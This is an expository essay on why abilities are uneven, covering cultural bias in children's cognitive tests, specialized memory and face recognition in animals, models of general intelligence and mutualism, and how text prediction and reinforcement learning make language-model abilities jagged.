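A psychologist who gave M a written arithmetic test would conclude that M was weak at arithmetic. The score would be accurate for school arithmetic but badly misleading about M's ability to work with numbers. This problem is easier to spot in a test that looks like schoolwork than in one that is supposed to measure something more basic.

Tests of executive function (planning and self-control), for example, typically ask a child to sort cards by color and then, for no practical reason, to sort the same cards by shape. In 2025 Ivan Kroupin and colleagues gave tasks like this to children aged 5 to 18. Some lived in the United Kingdom, some lived in communities with no formal schooling in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, and two other groups had some exposure to schooling. The children with little or no schooling performed very differently from the British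 children, sometimes in kind as well as in degree.

Kroupin and colleagues argue that the usual tasks measure a narrower skill than self-control, that of following arbitrary rules with materials unconnected to anything else, and that this skill develops mainly in societies with universal schooling. They don't conclude that these children lack self-control, which people need in every society. The results can't show that lessons alone produce the narrower skill, because British children also grow up with puzzles, board games and screens, and with adults who quiz them on things the adults already know.

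Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026) argue that Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that may be a fairer test for autistic people, presuppose experience with geometric shapes, visual puzzles and tests in general, although the puzzles seem even less dependent on school. For *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, they gave the children's version to 1,752 students aged 8 to 11 at free government schools in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna. On the existing Indian norms, 78.5% of the students had an IQ of 80 or below, compared with about 9% expected in a representative norm group.

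The old norms came from 338 children, all at private schools, and 94% of their parents had a diploma or degree. About two thirds of Indian students attend government schools, so Vogelzang and colleagues calculated new norms from their own sample. An 11-year-old who solves 16 of the 36 puzzles has an IQ below 60 on the old norms but about 95 on the new ones. The scores differ only because the comparison group changed, as with Ana and the professional editors.

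New norms don't make the test independent of schooling. They set the average score of government-school children to 100, but the gap in puzzles solved between them and private-school children remains. The study can't show what causes this gap, because the private-school children also had richer and better-educated parents.

One result does suggest that experience matters. When 629 of the children retook the test about a year later, their average rose from 18.5 puzzles to 21.4, while across the whole sample, children who were a year older solved only about 0.6 more. That 0.6 probably understates normal growth, because all the children were in their fourth or fifth year of school and the older ones may have been behind for their age. Still, a gain of about three puzzles is large enough to suggest that another year of school, or having seen the test before, helped. A benefit from schooling would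 fit the evidence from much larger studies that more education raises IQ.

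## How narrow are the abilities in which animals beat people?

Animals beat people at many tasks, but often because they have better senses or bodies, not better memory, learning or inference. A bat hunting in the dark emits high-pitched calls and listens for the echoes. The echo from a moth one meter away returns after about 5.8 milliseconds, and each extra centimeter of distance adds about 0.06 milliseconds. In 1973 James Simmons reported that big brown bats could tell which of two targets was closer when the distances differed by little more than a centimeter.

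People can't hear most of these calls, so the bat's success shows little about which species makes better use of what it hears. A fairer comparison gives people the same information in a form they can hear. In 1989 Whitlow Au and a colleague made this kind of comparison with dolphins, which also use sonar. They bounced dolphin-like clicks off underwater targets, recorded the echoes and played them to people at a slower speed. The listeners could tell the targets apart about as well as dolphins had in earlier experiments. On those tasks, the dolphins' advantage seems to have come mainly from producing and hearing the clicks. Sensing can't be sharply separated from thinking, though, since some bats have brain cells that respond only to echoes with a particular delay.

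### How to test for a specialization

A cognitive specialization is an ability that natural selection has strengthened for a particular ecological problem, without matching gains in other abilities. To show that a species has one, researchers compare it with a close relative that faces the problem less often. They need a task that resembles the problem and a control task that doesn't. If A and B are the two species' scores, the size of the specialization is

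(A − B on the relevant task) − (A − B on the control task)

Suppose species A gets 80% on the relevant task and species B gets 60%. If both get 70% on the control task, A's lead is 20 points larger on the relevant task, which suggests a specialization. If A also leads by 20 points on the control task, the difference between the two leads is zero, and A may do better on both tasks because it is cleverer, hungrier or less afraid of the laboratory.

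If the control task is so easy that both species get nearly everything right, a species that is better at everything will appear to be better only at the relevant task. An animal can also pass this test without beating people at anything, because the test compares it with its relatives.

### Seven thousand hiding places

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, spends the winter in the mountains of western North America, living mostly on pine seeds it buried in autumn. Balda and Kamil, in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, report that in a good year one nutcracker buries 22,000 to 33,000 seeds in more than 7,000 places. It spends less than 30 seconds on each cache and may return months later, when snow covers the ground. Nutcrackers also feed their young seeds buried the previous autumn.

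Wild nutcrackers find seeds in about 80% of the places where they dig. This figure is the share of digs that succeed, not the share of caches the birds find, so it doesn't show that they remember 7,000 places. A nutcracker that remembered 1,000 caches and dug only there could have the same success rate. Birds may also find food without remembering where it is, for example by searching the kinds of places they prefer. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* stresses the need to separate such habits from memory.

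Balda, Kamil and their colleagues therefore had birds bury seeds indoors, in cups of sand set into the floor, and removed all signs of digging before the birds returned. In one experiment, each cache was in a cluster of six cups, so a bird that searched at random would make an average of 2.5 mistakes before finding the seed. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays, which both depend heavily on stored seeds, were very accurate after 10 and 60 days but only modestly so after 150 and 250. Western scrub jays and Mexican jays, which depend less on stored seeds and live where winters are milder, also beat chance at every interval but generally made more mistakes. In an earlier experiment, nutcrackers remembered caches for up to 285 days.

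The control task was a test of color memory. In *Performance of 4 seed-caching corvid species in operant tests* (1995), Olson and colleagues tested the same four species, all members of the crow family (corvids), with spots of light on a screen. A bird pecked a red or green spot, waited, and then saw both colors. It got food if it pecked the color it hadn't just seen. The delay grew by 0.1 seconds after each correct choice and shrank by 0.2 seconds after each mistake. If p is the share of correct choices, the delay stops changing on average when

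0.1 × p = 0.2 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 2/3. The test therefore measures how long a bird can remember a color well enough to be right two thirds of the time. It can't be too easy, because the delay keeps growing for a bird that does well.

Nutcrackers and three species of jay did not differ reliably in color memory. When the same birds took an almost identical test of memory for a spot's position, the nutcrackers did far better than all three jays. Balda and Kamil argue that this rules out general intelligence or comfort in the laboratory as explanations, since either should have helped with colors too. Better judgment of distance doesn't explain the result either, because Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, found that nutcrackers were, if anything, less precise than jays at judging the distance between two landmarks on a screen.

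The table shows how the species compared across these and other tasks.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding their own caches after 7 days | Nutcrackers and pinyon jays beat scrub jays |
| Finding their own caches after 10 to 250 days | Nutcrackers and pinyon jays beat scrub jays and Mexican jays |
| Avoiding holes they had emptied five minutes earlier | Nutcrackers and pinyon jays beat scrub jays and Mexican jays |
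| Remembering the position of a spot on a screen | Nutcrackers beat all three jays |
| Remembering the color of a spot on a screen | No reliable differences |
| Remembering locations in a different maze | Pinyon jays and scrub jays beat nutcrackers |

The last row comes from *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000), which used a maze where some food locations changed from trial to trial and others stayed the same. That result is a real exception, and so is the pinyon jays' ordinary memory for positions on a screen. But nutcrackers did well in three quite different kinds of spatial task and not in the color task, which is fairly good evidence of specialization.

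Scrub jays don't have poor memories in general. *Why might animals remember?* describes experiments in which Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let the jays bury peanuts and wax worms. Jays prefer the worms, but worms rot. The jays looked for the worms if they had buried them recently, and for the peanuts if the worms had had time to rot. They therefore remembered what they had buried, where, and roughly how long ago. The comparisons with nutcrackers tested only memory for where food was buried.

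It is less clear that nutcrackers have better memories than people. In 1973 Lionel Standing showed volunteers 10,000 pictures for a few seconds each. When he later paired old pictures with new ones, the volunteers picked the old one 83% of the time. Someone who remembers a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest will be right k + (1 − k)/2 of the time, so 83% implies that they remembered about 66%, or 6,600 pictures. Their task was easier than the nutcrackers' in some ways, because the pictures were distinctive and the volunteers had to remember them for days, not months. A person might well fail to find enough of 7,000 buried caches to survive, but a fair comparison would require people to practice hiding and finding food for years.

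### Wasps that know each other's faces

Paper wasps are a clearer example of specialization. *Polistes fuscatus* queens often share a nest and compete for rank, and recognize one another by their facial markings. Queens of a close relative, *Polistes metricus*, usually nest alone and don't recognize individuals. Sheehan and Tibbetts (2011), in *Specialized Face Learning Is Associated with Individual Recognition in Paper Wasps*, tested how quickly each species could learn to tell two images apart.

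Researchers put each wasp in a T-shaped maze with an electrified floor and a safe zone in one arm. The safe arm changed from trial to trial, but the same image always marked it. They tested 12 wasps on each kind of image, and each wasp had 40 trials with one pair of images.

*P. fuscatus* learned to tell pairs of wasp faces apart faster and more accurately than simple patterns, which should be easier for an insect's visual system. It also did better with faces than with caterpillars, which paper wasps hunt, so familiarity alone can't explain the result. When Sheehan and Tibbetts digitally removed the antennae or rearranged the parts of the face, the wasps did much worse, even though the colors and markings were the same. *P. metricus*, by contrast, did better with patterns and caterpillars than with faces of its own species, which it told apart no better than chance.

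Sheehan and Tibbetts tested each species with the other's faces to check whether *P. metricus* faces are just hard to tell apart. *P. fuscatus* learned both sets better than *P. metricus* did. *P. metricus* could learn *P. fuscatus* faces to some extent, with 66% correct in the last ten trials, but removing the antennae from the pictures made no reliable difference. The two species did about equally well with patterns and caterpillars, and eye measurements suggest that *P. metricus* probably has the sharper vision.

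This result is close to ideal for the specialization test, because one species is better with faces and the two are similar on the control tasks. However, each group had only twelve wasps, and all were adults from the wild, so *P. fuscatus* may have had more practice with faces. Experience does seem to matter, since Tibbetts and colleagues reported in 2019 that *P. fuscatus* wasps raised in isolation did not develop individual face recognition. The specialization may therefore be partly a readiness to learn faces.

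These wasps' ability is narrow compared with other wasps' abilities, but it isn't superhuman. People can learn to distinguish two pictures in far fewer than 40 trials.

### What happens in a chickadee's brain

Chickadees also hide thousands of food items, one by one, and research on their brains suggests how they keep so many similar memories apart. In *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird* (2024), Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, which birds and mammals need for this kind of memory. The birds moved freely around an arena 76 centimeters across, where they could hide sunflower seeds in 128 holes covered by rubber flaps.

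More than half of the neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular area. Place cells respond similarly at neighboring holes, so they would be poor at distinguishing a full hole from an empty one five centimeters away. But when a chickadee hid a seed, a second pattern appeared on top of the first. Most excitatory neurons (those that stimulate other neurons) went quiet, while a few fired unusually strongly. A typical excitatory neuron fired above its average rate during only 7% of caches. Chettih and colleagues call this second pattern a barcode.

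Such patterns rarely get mixed up because they overlap so little. If 7 neurons out of 100 are active for each cache, there are about 16 billion possible combinations, and two random combinations share an average of only half a neuron. Real barcodes are messier than this, but even those for adjacent holes were nearly unrelated.

The barcode reappeared when the bird retrieved the seed. The barcode's similarity to brain activity during a retrieval was 3.0 at the hole where the seed was cached and 0.25 at the next hole, on a scale where 1 is the usual similarity between two visits to the same hole. Barcodes also differed between separate caches in the same hole, and brain activity during each retrieval most resembled activity during the cache just before it. So the barcode seems to mark a particular event, not just a place. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* proposes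 a model of how barcodes could help bind the parts of a memory together.

It is less clear whether chickadees can recall these memories at will. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, point out that the barcode appeared only around the time the bird reached the hole. They suggest that seeing the site triggers the memory, as a familiar street might remind you of a restaurant. That would be enough for a bird that regularly feeds where it hides food. But the arena was tiny compared with a forest, and averaging over many retrievals could have hidden earlier barcodes that appeared at varying times. Payne and Aronov (2025), in *Remote activation of place codes by gaze in a highly visual animal*, found that a chickadee's hippocampus also represents places the bird is only looking at, so seeing a site from a distance might trigger the memory.

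The barcodes don't show that caching birds have a unique kind of memory. The neurons involved were not a special class, and the experiment didn't include a non-caching species for comparison. Other animals may use barcodes for other events. There is some evidence that caching birds represent space differently. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Could food-caching birds help elucidate memory formation?*, the neuroscientist Hannah Payne says that spatial coding was more extensive and refined in a caching species than in a non-caching one, but that the research had covered only a couple of species.

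### Did a chimpanzee beat university students?

Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University, is famous for apparently beating people at a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes how three young chimpanzees and their mothers learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the key test, five numerals appeared in random positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The participant then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. The shortest time is too brief for a person to look from one numeral to the next.

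Ayumu got about 80% right at all three durations. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter and averaged well below Ayumu at 430 and 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have better working memory for numerals than human adults. According to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that humans gave up this sharp memory in exchange for abilities such as language.

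The chimpanzees had far more practice than the students. Each chimpanzee had 500 trials in this test, after long training on easier versions, while each student had 50. Silberberg and Kearns gave two people practice, and their accuracy with five numerals matched Ayumu's (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, 2009). In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that practiced students did at least as well as Ayumu. Two people are enough to refute the claim that human adults can't do this. Steve Faloon's digit span of about 80 likewise shows that a human memory skill can depend on practice.

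Ayumu may still do better than people when there are more numerals to remember. Matsuzawa later reported that Ayumu was about 80% accurate with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the task into an online game, which about 170 people played. Many of the better players came close to Ayumu with five numerals. With nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18% right.

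This doesn't settle the matter, because the typical player completed only 24 trials. The game was also easier than the original because it used consecutive numerals starting from 1. No study has had people practice eight numerals as intensively as Ayumu did. Roberts and Quillinan tested a version of the language explanation, in which the meanings of the numerals interfere with people's performance. If this were right, people should do better with meaningless symbols, but they did about 10 percentage points worse with unfamiliar symbols, colors and other substitutes.

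Even if Ayumu is better than any person, that wouldn't show that chimpanzees in general are better than people. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average. Establishing a difference between species would require testing many chimpanzees and people with equal practice, and including a control task on which chimpanzees had no advantage.

Other tests of chimpanzees' working memory give very different results. *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, a review by Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, compared with about seven for human adults. But one of the three researchers had first proposed that figure based on how chimpanzees crack nuts, a task not designed to measure memory span. In a search task described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the best chimpanzees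 remembered at least four boxes they had already opened, and one remembered more than seven. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as one item and how much an animal must do with it.

### Do animals' abilities rise and fall together?

The examples so far might suggest that an animal's mind is a collection of separate abilities. If so, an animal that is good at one task should be no better than average for its species at others, whereas people's scores on different tests usually correlate.

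In their 2017 review *The evolution of general intelligence*, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with a general factor like the human one, but warned that researchers hadn't yet shown that this factor measured intelligence. For example, a bold or hungry mouse may do well in every maze because it explores more. The results for chimpanzees conflict. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no single general factor in 106 chimpanzees in 2010, whereas William Hopkins and colleagues used many of the same tasks in 2014 and reported a partly heritable one in 99 chimpanzees.

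A general factor can also sound stronger than it is. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. If n tests all correlate at r, the first component accounts for

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

of the variation. With five tests this is 20% even when r is zero, and it reaches 38% when r is only about 0.22.

In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the correlations themselves. In a meta-analysis of 555 correlations between cognitive tasks in animals, they found an average of 0.185 and concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is fairly weak. By the formula for scatter, that average gives a spread within each animal of √(1 − 0.185), or about 0.90 SDs. For people, a correlation of 0.45 gives a spread of 0.74 SDs. Taken at face value, these figures mean that animals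 have more uneven profiles than people do, relative to others of their own species.

But much of that extra scatter could be noise. Researchers often test an animal only a few times, and its performance depends on whether it is hungry, frightened or distracted. If two tests have the same reliability (the correlation a test would have with itself on another occasion), then

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

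With a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 would mean a true correlation of 0.37. In 2018 Maxime Cauchoix and colleagues estimated that the repeatability of animals' cognitive performance averaged only 0.15 to 0.28. Correcting for reliability that low would easily raise the estimated true correlation to human levels, though such a correction isn't trustworthy. So the meta-analysis shows that animals' scores are weakly related, but their abilities could be more strongly related.

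Comparing species is different from comparing members of one species, because a species can be good at everything on average even if its members' scores on different tasks are unrelated. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined laboratory studies of primates and found that some groups, notably the great apes, did better than others across many kinds of task. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and similar behavior in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behavior tended to have many reports of the others, even after allowing for how much researchers had studied each species.

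These results are consistent with the nutcracker's specialization, because a broad difference between apes and lemurs can exist alongside narrow differences between closely related birds. The reports of wild behavior are weaker evidence than the laboratory studies, because people who expect a species to be clever may be more likely to notice and publish its clever acts.

### Human breadth

By the specialization test, people themselves seem to be apes specialized for social learning. In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else.

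In a 2024 paper, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi rejected theories that attribute human intelligence to a single change, such as better social reasoning or tool use. They call these "silver bullet" theories, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*. Cantlon and Piantadosi reviewed simple tasks and found that people did better than other animals on nearly all of them. Children learn to recognize images much faster than other primates, and people can learn many symbols where other animals learn a few. They argue that a general increase in the capacity to process information explains all of these differences.

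The idea depends on small increases in capacity producing large gains in ability, as could happen with memory. Someone who can hold two items in mind can compare one pair. Four items make 6 pairs, and seven make 21. The number of possible orders grows faster, from 2 for two items to 24 for four and 5,040 for seven. A modest difference in memory could therefore determine whether an animal can follow a long sentence or a complicated alliance.

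Herrmann and colleagues tested toddlers, so their results are not a serious problem for the capacity account. Human adults would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. Defenders of the account can reply that children acquire everything else through their early lead in social learning, though that seems to make social learning explain too much. The account is also better at explaining why people are good at many things than why a species is unusually good at one. More general capacity doesn't explain why nutcrackers remember positions well but colors no better than jays do, and it wouldn't predict that any chimpanzee could beat a person at remembering numerals.

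### Who chooses the tasks?

The claim that people do better than animals on virtually all tasks depends on which tasks are counted. Most tests of animals use things that human researchers can see, hear and think of measuring, and many use symbols or screens that people invented. If the list included more tasks like tracking a scent, navigating in the dark or finding last autumn's seeds, human abilities would look much more uneven. Researchers can't solve this by choosing tasks at random, because no one has a complete list of possible tasks.

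Comparisons between close relatives are less vulnerable to this problem, because a researcher who knows how the animals live, such as which birds depend on stored seeds or which wasps share a nest, can predict in advance which species should do better and on which task. The narrow strengths of nutcrackers and *P. fuscatus* are therefore the best evidence of uneven abilities in animals. Claims that an animal is brilliant at one thing and hopeless at the rest usually have much weaker support, because they compare the animal with people on tasks that people chose, often after only one of the two has practiced.

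## How do evolution, development and training produce uneven abilities?

Evolution, childhood development and AI training all improve some abilities more than others, and they differ most in what happens when an ability is weak. A nutcracker that can't find the seeds it has stored will starve, however well it flies. But training may not penalize a language model for being unable to do laundry, because the training need not include laundry tasks.

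### Survival tests abilities together

A better memory spreads through a species by natural selection only if it leads to more surviving offspring. Whether it does depends on the species' niche, or way of life. Memory for hiding places, for example, helps a nutcracker more than it helps a scrub jay.

Abilities also require energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues estimated that vision takes 5–15% of the resting energy of a small Mexican river fish, depending on the fish's size. Populations of the same species that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, and saving energy is probably one of the reasons.

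An ability can therefore fall to nothing if the niche doesn't require it. But an animal has to be good enough at everything the niche does require. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, lists these requirements as the "four Fs": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. Suppose an animal reproduces only if it finds food, escapes predators and attracts a mate, and its chances of doing so are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If these are independent, its chance of doing all three is

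0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162

Suppose an animal's chance of survival is the product of scores for three abilities, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, which comes to 0.162. Raising one of the 0.9s to 1 would increase this to 0.18. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 would increase it to 0.243, a gain 4.5 times as large. When survival depends on several abilities at once, selection is strongest on the weakest of them, other things being equal. In real life, one ability can make up for another, so a fast runner can get by with poor hearing. Still, this is a good reason to expect even very specialized animals to be competent at everything their lives demand.

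Much of that competence is present at birth or soon after. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. An animal that can function well from birth is more likely to survive its first month than one that must spend it learning. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up, or when the details vary from place to place. A fruit-eating animal may be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

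The genome can't contain a full plan of a large brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too few. Zador concludes that the genome must encode general rules for wiring the brain, and that learning fills in the rest. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how a short set of instructions could produce a circuit that works with almost no learning.

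The data behind these rules come from the lives of what Zador calls "countless quadrillions" of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Each life contributes little more information than a count of offspring, which is one reason evolution is so slow.

### Abilities that support one another

Human development takes about two decades and draws on one child's experiences. What improves depends partly on hunger, curiosity, praise and school, not on any single score. Children also choose many of their own experiences. In an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell stresses that people actively look for information and intervene in the world to get it.

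Abilities may also help each other grow. A child who understands what a sentence is about can work out some of its grammar, and a child who knows the grammar can guess the meaning of a new word. The psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues built a theory of intelligence on this idea, called mutualism, borrowing the mathematics from ecologists who study species that benefit each other. As van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, each ability grows partly by itself and partly because of the others. With only two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the growth rate of x₁ is

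a₁ × x₁ × (1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁ × M × x₁ × x₂/K₁

Here a₁ sets the speed of growth, and K₁ is the ceiling that x₁ would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. M is the strength of the support from x₂. The growth rate of x₂ has the same form. Growth stops when both rates are zero, which happens when

x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁

Suppose the ceilings are 10 and 4, and M is 0.5. The abilities then settle at 16 and 12, since 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 and 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12. The stronger ability is now about 1.33 times as high as the weaker one, compared with 2.5 times without support. The weaker ability gains more because its partner is stronger. Even if its ceiling were close to zero, it would reach about 6.7.

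The last column of the table shows how strongly the two abilities would correlate across people if their ceilings were unrelated and varied equally.

| Support (M) | Stronger ability | Weaker ability | Ratio | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 12 | 1.33 | 0.8 |

Mutual support can thus produce a positive manifold without any general ability. Most pairs of mental tests correlate well below 0.8, so support of 0.5 would be too strong if there were only two abilities. With many abilities, weaker links add up. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* notes that the links can also be sparse or run in only one direction.

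In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Rogier Kievit and colleagues looked for such links by testing 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retesting 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fit the data better than g theory or investment theory. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*. But neither study tested whether raising someone's vocabulary improves their reasoning, and a good school could improve both. Experiments that train one ability, such as working memory, have found little or no improvement in distantly related ones. Mutualism could still be right if the links are weak and take years to have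 an effect, but that would also make it harder to test.

The main rival theory without a general ability is Godfrey Thomson's, which van der Maas and colleagues call the sampling model. In this theory, test scores correlate because different tests use some of the same mental processes, not because abilities help each other. The correlations would disappear if psychologists could design tests that each measured only one process. The theory still limits unevenness, because someone can't easily be superb at one test and hopeless at another that uses most of the same processes.

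The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to the sampling model, in which abilities draw on shared processes. They argued that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the others. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for these objections is solid, and think shared processes and mutual support may both be real. Kievit's 2017 finding that one ability predicts later growth in another fits mutual support more naturally than shared processes, though the study did not test the sampling model.

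### Learning from recorded text

A language model starts with nothing like a child's innate abilities, though its designers choose the structure of its network. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. A separate program then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to make the actual next word more probable. These steps repeat an enormous number of times, on text that may include web pages, books, computer code and video transcripts.

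The training score is an average over all this text, so a weak ability affects it very differently from how it affects survival. If the hypothetical animal's chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 were scores on three equally common kinds of text, their average would be 0.67. Improving any one of them by 0.1 would raise the average by about 0.03, so training would put no extra pressure on the weakest. Rare subjects count for even less, and a model could be useless at predicting one word in a million with hardly any change in its score.

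Training a model to predict text produces broad abilities, because people write about so many things and the same grammar, facts and patterns of argument recur across subjects. Models tend to be strongest in subjects with a lot of detailed writing, such as programming, and weakest at things people do but don't write down.

Text records what people did or said, but usually not the mental processes that led to it. A published proof, for instance, seldom includes the abandoned attempts or how the mathematician noticed that they were failing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes much of AI's jaggedness to this gap. The paper uses the term "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from it, including monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, reading other people's feelings and learning throughout life.

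When asked to build a web app for practicing chess positions in which one move gives checkmate, three leading models of late 2025 wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often the app failed because its chess positions were impossible. In further sessions, one model kept making this mistake even though it had received feedback and had already imported software that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the code but would probably check that the puzzles worked.

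Mineault and colleagues also compare how success falls as tasks get longer. If errors that ruin a task occur at a constant rate, tasks completed 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as tasks completed half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people, so people's success falls more slowly on very long tasks. Mineault and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to notice and repair errors. But mixing skilled and unskilled people, or easy and hard tasks, would also lower the ratio, even without error repair.

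The general argument is plausible, but it can easily become circular if the main evidence that a process is missing from the data is that models lack it. The list of missing abilities may also be out of date in places. It includes coming up with new explanations, but a few months later an AI model devised the construction that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mineault and colleagues reasonably propose testing the argument by collecting about 500 hours of data on how people think, such as eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain recordings, and seeing whether training models on it helps.

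### Learning from answers a program can check

Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the answer. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected about 92,000 such problems. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. For science, where correct answers can be worded differently, a small language model judged whether the answer matched. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

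Problems like these are much easier to find in some subjects than in others. After filtering, the collection had 54,400 mathematics problems and 18,100 coding problems but only 3,600 science problems. A model's skill at mathematics and programming can therefore keep improving as long as developers pay for more attempts. Tact and good judgment have no answer key, so developers usually train another model on people's preferences and use it to score responses.

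Reinforcement learning may not improve a very weak ability at all, because it needs successes to reinforce. If a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time, 16 attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is under 2%. In this respect, reinforcement learning is almost the opposite of natural selection in the earlier example, where the weakest essential ability was under the most pressure.

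Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical account of why training produces peaks and gaps. Training changes the weights in whatever direction most quickly reduces the model's error. An ability improves to the extent that its own direction of improvement lines up with that one. Shu and Wei calculate each ability's share of the total effect and call it optimization energy, though it has nothing to do with electricity. Abilities that do a lot to reduce the error get a large share. Suppose the training objective is

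error = short-term prediction error + ε × long-term planning error

where ε is close to zero. An ability that helps only with long-term planning will improve very slowly, even if the model is large enough to learn it.

Shu and Wei argue that an uneven distribution of updates must lead to uneven gains. This follows if each ability's share of updates stays constant during training, but not in general. Suppose ability A gets three quarters of all updates, all early in training, and ability B gets the rest later, when each update achieves three times as much. A and B then gain the same amount. The theory is also untested, but researchers could test it by checking whether uneven updates early in training predict uneven abilities later.

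Their account also has a counterpart to mutualism. Training one ability also improves another if the directions that improve them are similar, but makes it worse if those directions conflict. M plays a similar role in van der Maas's equation, though it usually represents one ability helping another. In AI the effect can easily be harmful, as experiments on real models show.

### Does training in mathematics or code improve anything else?

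Training a model on one kind of task often makes its abilities more uneven, but the effect on another task depends on the training method, that task and the model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other areas. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised the copy's coding score from 29.7% to 40.6% and left its instruction-following score almost unchanged at 70%. Copies that instead learned to imitate a larger model's solutions fell to 22–24% in coding and about 42% in following instructions.

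Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning can also do harm. They trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on mathematics problems from the same source. The table gives some of the models' scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
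| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen worse at using tools and Gemma better at it, but it improved Qwen's common sense about time and weakened Gemma's. Some of these changes may reflect how a model presents its answers rather than what it can do. Still, they rule out the simple claim that training in mathematics makes an AI model better at everything.

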